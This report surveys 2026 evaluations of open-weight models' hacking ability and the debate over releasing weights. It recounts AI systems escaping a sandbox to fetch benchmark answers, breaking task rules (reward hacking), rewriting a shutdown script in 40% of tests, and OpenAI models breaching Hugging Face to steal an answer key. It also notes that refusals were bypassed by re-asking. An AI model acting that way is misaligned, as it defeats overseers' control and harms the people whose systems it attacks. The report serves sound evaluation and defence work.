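| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
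| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded from these results that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The upper figure comes from GLM-5.2. V4-Pro was further behind on the range, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when Anthropic released it. The estimate therefore describes the strongest open-weight model available, the one a capable attacker would choose.

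The significance of a gap in months depends on how fast closed models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task these models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model 4 months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one 7 months behind about 36% as long. The older gap of 6 to 10 months would correspond to 41% and 23%, so open-weight models had gained ground by this measure too.

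But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than the trend predicted. GLM-5.2 had matched models released before that jump, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Adding four to seven months to April is therefore not a reliable way to estimate when anyone will be able to download a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

AISI also compared costs, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Tasks that both models always solve are probably easier, so the ratios may differ on hard tasks. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other hosts.

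Low prices let an attacker make many attempts. By AISI's estimates, one full run of The Last Ones on Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs on V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if runs fail for different, partly accidental reasons, but if the model always stops at a step it doesn't know how to perform, 71 runs may get no further than one.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns against applying the estimate to other dangers, such as biological ones. Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

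### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They chose only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
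|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress on The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution (41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores. The benchmark uses 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. It gives partial credit for intermediate milestones, so K3 could score 32% without a complete success. *Arbitrary code execution*, the most serious result, means an attacker can run any program on the target.

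K3 may still be able to do this occasionally, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would fail all 41 about one time in 20. But the difference between zero and about 20 successes is far too large to be chance. The difference was also short-lived. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

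The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking may result from distillation, since Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of any answers copied from Claude. The joint assessment did not test that idea.

K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten runs, which GLM-5.2 had not done. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They had previously seen four publicly released closed models complete the range, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a model that completes the range a quarter of the time would still have about a 24% chance of completing it no more than once in ten runs.

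AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten runs, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, came next with 16. K3's average of 17 was slightly better, which fits a gap of somewhat under six months. K3's first full completion came less than four months after Mythos Preview's, but K3 was still less reliable, as a newer version of Mythos Preview had since completed the range in six of ten runs. The size of the gap therefore depends on the measure, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can tolerate many failures.

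K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. To measure the full ability of the American models, AISI and CAISI had switched off the filters that normally surround them. That is the right way to compare capability, but customers of the American services get the filters too, while someone with a private copy of K3 gets a model that will attempt such attacks. K3 may therefore have added more to what criminals could do than its distance from the best closed models suggests.

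### Endurance and hacking skill

An agent that does well on single tasks can still do badly on a 32-step attack, because each step usually depends on the last. The agent also needs to work reliably over many steps, as it would in a long web search or programming task.

The earlier calculation for long chains, in which one failure ends the run, also applies here. With a success rate of p per step, an agent completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average. The averages in the joint assessment would correspond to these values:

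| | Average steps | Success per step | Predicted completions | Reported completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.3% | 8% | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 in 10 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 or 7 in 10 |

By this calculation, K3's success rate per step is only 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the strongest American models, but this is enough to put it more than 11 steps behind. The calculation also predicts more full completions than occurred for all three models. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, or some of the harder steps may come late in the attack.

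GLM-5.2's runs fit that explanation. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking knowledge for the next step or had lost control of a long task. Fixing the first problem might require special training, while any improvement in long-running agents could help with the second, including those that developers make for ordinary programming.

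Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that GLM-5.2 struggles to sustain long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the company ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tasks. Among the short technical tasks, GLM-5.2 solved three that required several stages of work and a change of approach after the first attempt failed. It solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, which are attacks with many stages. It often explored the target successfully or completed an early stage, but failed to carry that progress through the rest of the attack. The third set contained open-ended research problems on real software, and the model made some relevant progress on these but solved none.

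GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GLM-5.2 on the multi-stage attacks, although Irregular places all four in a similar range of overall ability. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's techniques are comparably sophisticated and that the main gap is in sustaining a long attack. Giving each model a single number for ability, as CAISI does, can hide such a gap, because two models can have the same number while one is better at short tasks and the other at long ones.

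AISI found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and it expects that Mythos Preview would have gone further with more tokens. Scores on the range therefore depend on the token budget, and an attacker can use a larger budget than the test allowed.

### Undefended networks

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. AISI's designers built a complete route through it, so the agent can count on there being a next step. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. The range has no security software to detect intruders and no staff to respond to them. The agent also isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can act without stealth and retry whatever fails.

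Alarms alone could change the results a great deal. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the intruder out, even an agent that made no mistakes would finish only 19% of the time. A less reliable agent would finish even less often, because each failed attempt would add another chance of detection. Cheap retries, one of the main advantages of an open-weight model, would help less against a network that responds.

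Other differences make the range harder than real life. The agent works alone, but a criminal with some skill could watch a stalled run and supply the missing step. Criminals can also look for easier targets. Many organisations have old software and nobody monitoring their systems, and K3's one completion is fairly direct evidence of what it could do on networks like theirs.

Some early evidence comes from tests with defences. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) describes an open set of ranges on which leading AI systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks and in some cases got past the security software on individual machines. The systems still did not face human defenders who investigate and respond. The British government's *When AI leaves the lab*, an article about using the same models for defence, also cautions that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding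 of real use.

AISI expects its undefended ranges to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten runs. AISI is adding active defences, which consist of monitoring, protection on individual machines and responses to attacks in progress.

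## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data, October to December 2026

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in November. The company had removed hacking-related material from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on that material. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model attacked simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June with restricted access.

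### More reinforcement learning on the same base

K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3 and has the same million-token context window. Moonshot AI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, with tasks from hundreds of fields. To support this training, the company reworked most of its training system, including the simulated computers, the scheduling of trajectories and the processing of long records. It also built a shared platform for checking the quality of practice environments. These checks matter more as the number of fields grows, because a faulty grader in any field rewards the wrong behaviour.

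Moonshot's main claim concerns Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new version of the command-line test that has limited computing resources and strict checks for each task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. K3 scored 88.3% in July, but on version 2.1. If version 4.0 is about as large as version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, the 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 would be less than one task, and K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be about seven tasks.

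Moonshot published all three scores itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. The general claim had some outside support at launch. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked the model above the other open-weight models and GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index.

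K3.1 Pro also improved on tests that Moonshot designed. It scored 61.2% on the company's benchmark of long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95%. On a stress test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

In one demonstration, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of human walking from an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 assignments and 420 reviews, the simulated body went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to improve the arm movements, K3.1 Pro stopped adjusting the reward and ran experiments to find out how the body responded to different inputs.

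### Hacking skill as a by-product

To write an exploit, an agent reads a program, guesses which unexpected input might break it, sends that input, examines the result and revises the guess. Fixing ordinary bugs involves a similar loop, so training on debugging can improve an agent's hacking even if the data contains no hacking.

Z.ai reported something similar about GLM-5.3 in August. *实测GLM-5.3* (2026), a hands-on review on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvement came from further post-training. Z.ai wrote that as this training increased, the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. Its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into attacks, but only from 77.2% to 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws. Defenders can also use this ability, and Z.ai reported that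 its model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

These results do not separate the effect of general training from that of any security exercises Z.ai included. Moonshot's experiment comes closer, because the company trained one version with the hacking material and one without it. Constantin gives these scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
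|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |

The version trained with the hacking material gained about 57 points over K3, and the released version gained about 48, so more than four-fifths of the improvement remained after the removal. The simplest explanation is that most of the gain came from training on other subjects.

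Another possibility is that the removal missed relevant material. Some of the remaining training tasks, such as those in systems programming, may have taught skills close to hacking. Moonshot's score for long coding tasks rose by only about 5 points, far less than its score for exploits. But the two scales are not comparable, and a small improvement in debugging might be enough for the model to succeed at many exploit tasks it had previously failed. Outsiders could more easily tell the two explanations apart if Moonshot published a description of what it removed and what it kept.

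### What a drop of 9.5 points shows

A small drop in score near the top of a scale can hide a larger change. The released version failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% failed by the version with the hacking material. If removing the material mainly reduced performance on the hardest exploits, a test with more of them would show a wider gap.

The drop may also be due to chance. All four scores in the table match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. If the test has 21 tasks and each version tried every task once, the released version failed four and the version without the removal failed two. Two equally capable versions would split six failures at least that unevenly about two-thirds of the time, so the experiment would be weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be due to chance.

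A larger test, or many attempts at each task, would give a firmer answer. Moonshot has not released the test, so other researchers cannot repeat it or judge how its tasks relate to the removed data. If the removed data contained exercises in the same style as the test, part of the drop may reflect less practice with that style, and an attacker would notice little difference. If the tasks rely mostly on ordinary programming skill, the test may understate what the model lost. Outsiders can run the released weights on public tests such as ExploitBench, but only Moonshot has the other version for comparison.

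Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, even though it makes the company's own safeguard look only modestly effective. Developers who say they filter training data seldom report how much the filtering reduced the ability they were worried about.

### The principle behind the removal

Moonshot said it did not want the release to extend what freely available models can do, which is a marginal-risk standard. By Moonshot's count, the version trained with the hacking material would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points, and the released version trailed it by 4.7. The removal therefore brought K3.1 Pro within the standard, but on a test of 21 tasks each margin would be one task.

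The principle sets no fixed limit, so critics could object that the baseline rises with each release. K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many of the tasks as K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier. It counts as adding little only because DeepSeek had already released a model that scored higher.

It also matters which hacking skill the developer measures. Moonshot's comparison with V4.1-Flash covers exploits. AISI tested attacks on whole networks and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level there. On AISI's evidence, the release advanced what open-weight models can do. Both results can be correct, since a model can be second at writing exploits and first at completing a long attack. A developer that wants to avoid such an advance would have to check each important skill separately.

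### Could fine-tuning restore the missing skill?

Anyone with enough hardware can train K3.1 Pro on security material. Moonshot's removal of hacking data is probably easier to reverse than the biology filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues trained small models from scratch on filtered text. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so the removal could affect only later training, and whatever K3 had already learned about software flaws was still in the weights.

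Later training more than doubled GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score without a new base model, although Z.ai has far more computing power and expertise than most attackers. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking in OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test, which makes the outcome less certain. But gpt-oss struggled mainly with long tasks, which K3.1 Pro handles much better, so extra security knowledge might help K3.1 Pro more.

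A direct test would be to fine-tune the released weights on public security material and measure how quickly the score rises towards 90.5%. It would also need a control copy of the model, trained for as long on unrelated material. The experiment would be expensive because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but software for fine-tuning K3 is already public.

Many attackers would not need to recover the lost ability, because the model already solves 81% of the tasks and they can retry the ones it fails. A search tool could also supply some of the removed information, as with filtered biology data. The removal is more likely to matter for techniques that are poorly documented or that take long practice to use well.

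### AISI's three new ranges

AISI tested K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models ran in the same harness, with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and without internet access. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro unmodified through an API.

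The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network. Every machine runs antivirus software, the weaker ways of logging in are disabled, and traffic carries cryptographic signatures. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a 23-step route.

Doing Life Advanced starts the model outside the network with no login details. The model can reach only a website that the designers deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind it have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges.

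Zero Energy is the hardest of the three because its designers did not build in a route for the attacker. A security review had found no known way in.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports the complete attacks on each range, and Faisal gives the number of attempts on Zero Energy:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
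| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro's apparent lead is not meaningful with so few attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Average progress is a better basis for comparison, and the models were also close by that measure. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

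These averages also suggest that the last few steps of the attack were much harder than the rest. K3.1 Pro's three successful runs account for 69 of its roughly 200 completed steps, so its seven failed runs completed about 19 steps each on average. If every step carried the same risk of failure, an agent that averaged 20 of 23 steps would finish more than three-quarters of its runs, but K3.1 Pro finished only three of its ten.

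AISI put the cost of a successful run at about $42 and gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one complete attack would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may cost more, because a stuck agent can keep using tokens until the budget runs out. Both amounts are small compared with a skilled person's wages for the same work.

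Moonshot had removed hacking data, but K3.1 Pro had no refusals that could stop this kind of attack. It refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately and reported no refusals on its attack tasks.

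Despite the antivirus software, the three ranges had the same main limits as The Last Ones, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. None of the networks used cloud services. AISI cautions that neither of the ranges K3.1 Pro completed "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

The results on Zero Energy support that caution for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, but not for the best closed models. AISI had reported a week earlier that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy, and Faisal adds that they did so in every run they completed. K3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, so a model can have a higher average score and still lack the skill that matters most to a defender.

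### Ignored instructions and a rewritten shutdown script

Testers in late 2026 also looked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. Constantin reports that K3 came under scrutiny in August for escaping a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. This was a more active form of the contamination seen in earlier search tests, because K3 had to get around a barrier to reach the answers.

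Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. It gained access to protected services, set up alternative connections through the networks and coordinated its work across several machines. GLM-5.2 had completed no multi-stage attacks in Irregular's earlier tests. The GLM-5.3 result shows which attacks the model can complete but not how reliably, because one success was enough to count. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical.

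In other tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly broke this rule and reached correct answers by doing so. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls this cheating, a stronger term than Irregular's "reward hacking". Training that rewards only the final result gives a model no reason to follow rules about how to reach it. Irregular warns that tests that check only for success can also miss this kind of rule-breaking.

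A model that recalls the official answer also appears better at writing new code than it is. The greater concern in ordinary use is that people running a private copy rely heavily on written instructions, such as telling an agent not to touch certain files or contact customers. If a model ignores these instructions when they get in the way of the task, the harness needs to enforce the limits, for example by withholding access to those files.

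Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the version of the model that DeepSeek released on 13 August for a more worrying kind of disobedience. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but the two parties agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. Concordia therefore had more independence than METR had in its review of gpt-oss, where OpenAI had to approve the published text.

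The assessment covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. An agent with a command line can edit such a script like any other file. A model trained to finish tasks may do this because it treats the shutdown as an obstacle, even if it has no wish to survive.

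Concordia stresses that the behaviour occurred in scripted tests, not in live use. A test can make the shutdown script unusually easy to find and the conflict between shutdown and the task unusually clear, so 40% is not an estimate of how often the model would resist a real user, but it is too high to dismiss as a rare error. The condition without guardrails is the relevant one for people who run their own copy.

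The wider findings were more reassuring. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Concordia found V4 Pro had only a "limited capacity" to replicate itself or deceive its developers. Concordia also found the August version substantially safer than the April one. It tested the model only through its inputs and outputs, so the results apply to V4 Pro before anyone modifies it.

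A practical defence is to keep an agent's shutdown mechanism out of its reach. If the harness runs outside the machine the agent controls, editing files on that machine will not stop the harness from ending the run. People who host their own agents have to set this up themselves.

### Three months behind, or seven

AISI concludes that the gap in hacking capability is still broadly the four to seven months it estimated in July. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The US government's CAISI estimated in September that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, was about four months behind.

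The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap |
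|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for GLM-5.3 | September | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, for K3.1 Pro | 3 December | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| AISI, for K3.1 Pro | 8 December | Attacks on networks | About 4½ months |

Part of the difference comes from which abilities are measured. Raschka calculated the gap from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores, which cover many kinds of work. Open-weight models appear to be closer to the leaders on those benchmarks than in hacking.

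The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed models are compared. Raschka compared K3.1 Pro with publicly available models, whereas AISI compared it with Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. If a company keeps its strongest hacking model from the public, an estimate based on public models will understate the gap. The restricted model is the better comparison for defenders, because attackers may soon be able to download a model with similar abilities.

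Epoch AI published its estimate of the gap a week before K3.1 Pro came out, so it could not include that model. Because developers release models at intervals, the gap can change by months in a single day, and an estimate made just before a major open release will usually be larger than one made just after it.

Even for one pair of models, the measured lag depends on the end date. K3.1 Pro became available about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but nobody could download it until November, when the gap was closer to five months. Mythos 5 was about six months old when AISI published its results in December. AISI counts to the release of the open-weight model, which is a sensible way to measure how fast developers catch up, but the download date would matter more to someone planning defences.

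Models with matching scores can also differ in abilities that the test does not measure. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both scored zero on the Zero Energy range, so their scores do not show which came closer to completing it. The GPT-6 models can complete it, which means the best closed models had already advanced beyond Mythos 5. The time open-weight models took to match Mythos 5 does not show how long they will take to match GPT-6.

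AISI cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will reach the December 2026 level between April and July, and anyone will then be able to download a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy.

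## The dispute over publishing weights and the conditions proposed, July to December 2026

Even people who expect open-weight models to match today's best closed models at hacking in 2027 disagree about releasing weights. Some want developers to keep publishing them, others want developers to stop once models reach a dangerous level, and a third group wants each release to depend on tests. In December 2026 DeepSeek, whose R1 had done most to popularise open-weight reasoning models, published a policy of the third kind.

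### The case for publishing

DeepSeek explains why it is staying open in a 12-page summary of its risk policy, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that users can build their own defences on an open model, which makes society less dependent on any single provider.

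Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known security argument for open release in July 2024. He wrote that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can keep attackers in check because they have more computing power. He added that hostile states are good at stealing secrets, so withholding the weights might mainly deprive friendly users of them.

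More computing power helps defenders find flaws first, but it helps less with installing the repairs, which can take months in a hospital with old equipment. An attacker needs only one organisation that is late to install them. Zuckerberg himself grew more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Open release also spreads power, since nobody can cut off a user's access to weights they have already downloaded. But users still depend on the few companies that can afford to train the next model, and by late 2026 most of the leading open-weight developers were Chinese. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University issue brief, that Chinese government support has played a substantial part in these models' success and may not continue.

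### The case for holding weights back

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at an electronics shop. The comparison exaggerates what today's models can do, but the argument behind it does not depend on the exaggeration. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published, whatever testers go on to find.

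In December, AISI reported that K3.1 Pro is as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks. By then, the weights had been public for weeks. A closed developer could have responded by adding filters or checking its customers, but Moonshot could do so only on its own service.

The safeguards built into the weights have not made up for this. Fine-tuning removes refusals, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's attack tasks even without it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, as they would be on a private copy.

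Restriction works only if every capable developer takes part. If five companies can each train a dangerously capable model, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it closed, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. Supporters of release conclude, as in the marginal-risk argument, that a company holding back alone gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. Supporters of restriction can answer that this is a reason for governments to impose a common rule, and that even a few months' delay has some value.

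### Release on conditions

Tse and colleagues propose making release depend on tests with hostile fine-tuning. Moonshot applied its own condition by removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce their advanced models' hacking ability before releasing the weights. All of these companies want to keep publishing weights.

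Their position is strongest when closed models are well ahead. If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in June and an open-weight model can't until November, defenders have five months to use the closed model to find and repair such flaws in their own software. During that time, the closed model's developer can filter requests and ban attackers. By the time the open-weight model is released, defenders have repaired some of these flaws, and everyone gets the model's other benefits.

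This argument depends on defenders being able to use the closed model in the meantime, but in July 2026 a company under attack could not use it.

### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

Over the weekend of 11 July, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the models described here. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had altered any public models or datasets.

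Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent it was. OpenAI then disclosed that the attackers were its own models. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in a sandbox, using ExploitGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went to get them.

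*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the attack. The models uploaded a dataset containing hidden commands. When one of Hugging Face's servers processed it, the commands ran, and the models collected credentials from that server. They then used ordinary configuration mistakes to reach the production database and read the answer key. The attack took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

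SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. To work out what the intruder had done in more than 17,000 recorded actions, the team first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The requests included logs full of working attack commands and exploit code, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked them because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

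The team ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, on Hugging Face's own hardware, so its requests did not pass through an outside filter. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* adds that the team did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside service, which would have been a risk during a breach. Elcomsoft also observes that usage policies restricted only the defenders, because the attacker had none to obey.

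According to most accounts, Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intruder, and GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the intruder's actions afterwards. Some headlines went further and credited GLM-5.2 with containing the attack. The reconstruction was still important, because a company cannot be sure it has blocked every route into its systems until it knows which ones the intruder used.

Fortune (2026) places the breach among the first real attacks by autonomous agents, and both sides of the dispute can cite it as evidence. It is the best recorded example of a defender gaining from open weights. It also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent an accident, since the weights of the stronger of the two attacking models had never left OpenAI. But OpenAI controlled both models, so it could identify them, examine what they had done and change how it ran its tests. If a stranger had been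 running a private copy, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible.

The case gives less support to publishing every new model. Reading logs is easier than planning an attack, and an older open-weight model might have been able to read them, perhaps more slowly. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open weights. A developer of closed models could remove much of the problem by verifying defenders in advance and restricting them less. However, a company that had not registered before an attack would still lose time, and its credentials would still go to an outside service.

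GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse to work with attack code, which also worried outside testers. CAISI had found that it never refused to write exploits when the request gave no malicious reason. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse anything that looked like attack code, and had made that training hard to remove, the defenders would have been blocked, as they were with Claude. For hacking, at least, a safeguard that judges only the text of a request will inevitably block some defenders or help some attackers. Closed developers can also use what they know about the customer.

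### Whose copy did the attackers use?

Criminals and spies have used open-weight models in real attacks, but reports of misuse often don't say how the attacker got access to the model. An attacker can use a model such as DeepSeek's through the developer's own service, through another company that hosts it, or by running a private copy. The developer's service would exist even if DeepSeek had never published any weights. Other companies can host the model because of the release, but they can still monitor and ban the attacker. Only an attacker running a private copy avoids service-level safeguards altogether.

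In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker found devices with weak passwords and used AI to plan the next steps and write tools. A separate analysis of files on the attacker's exposed server identified the models as DeepSeek and Claude. Amazon described the AI services as commercial, which suggests that the attacker used hosted models instead of running downloaded weights. If so, the case is weak evidence about the effects of publishing weights, because DeepSeek could have offered the same service with its weights closed, and the attacker also used Claude, a closed model.

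A closer case dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware used Hugging Face's hosted service to send plain-language descriptions of tasks to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and ran the commands that came back. This model is small enough to run on a single processor, so the attackers could easily have set up their own copy. They may have preferred the hosted one because traffic to a well-known site attracts little attention. But the host could cut off the malware's access to the model by cancelling the keys built into it.

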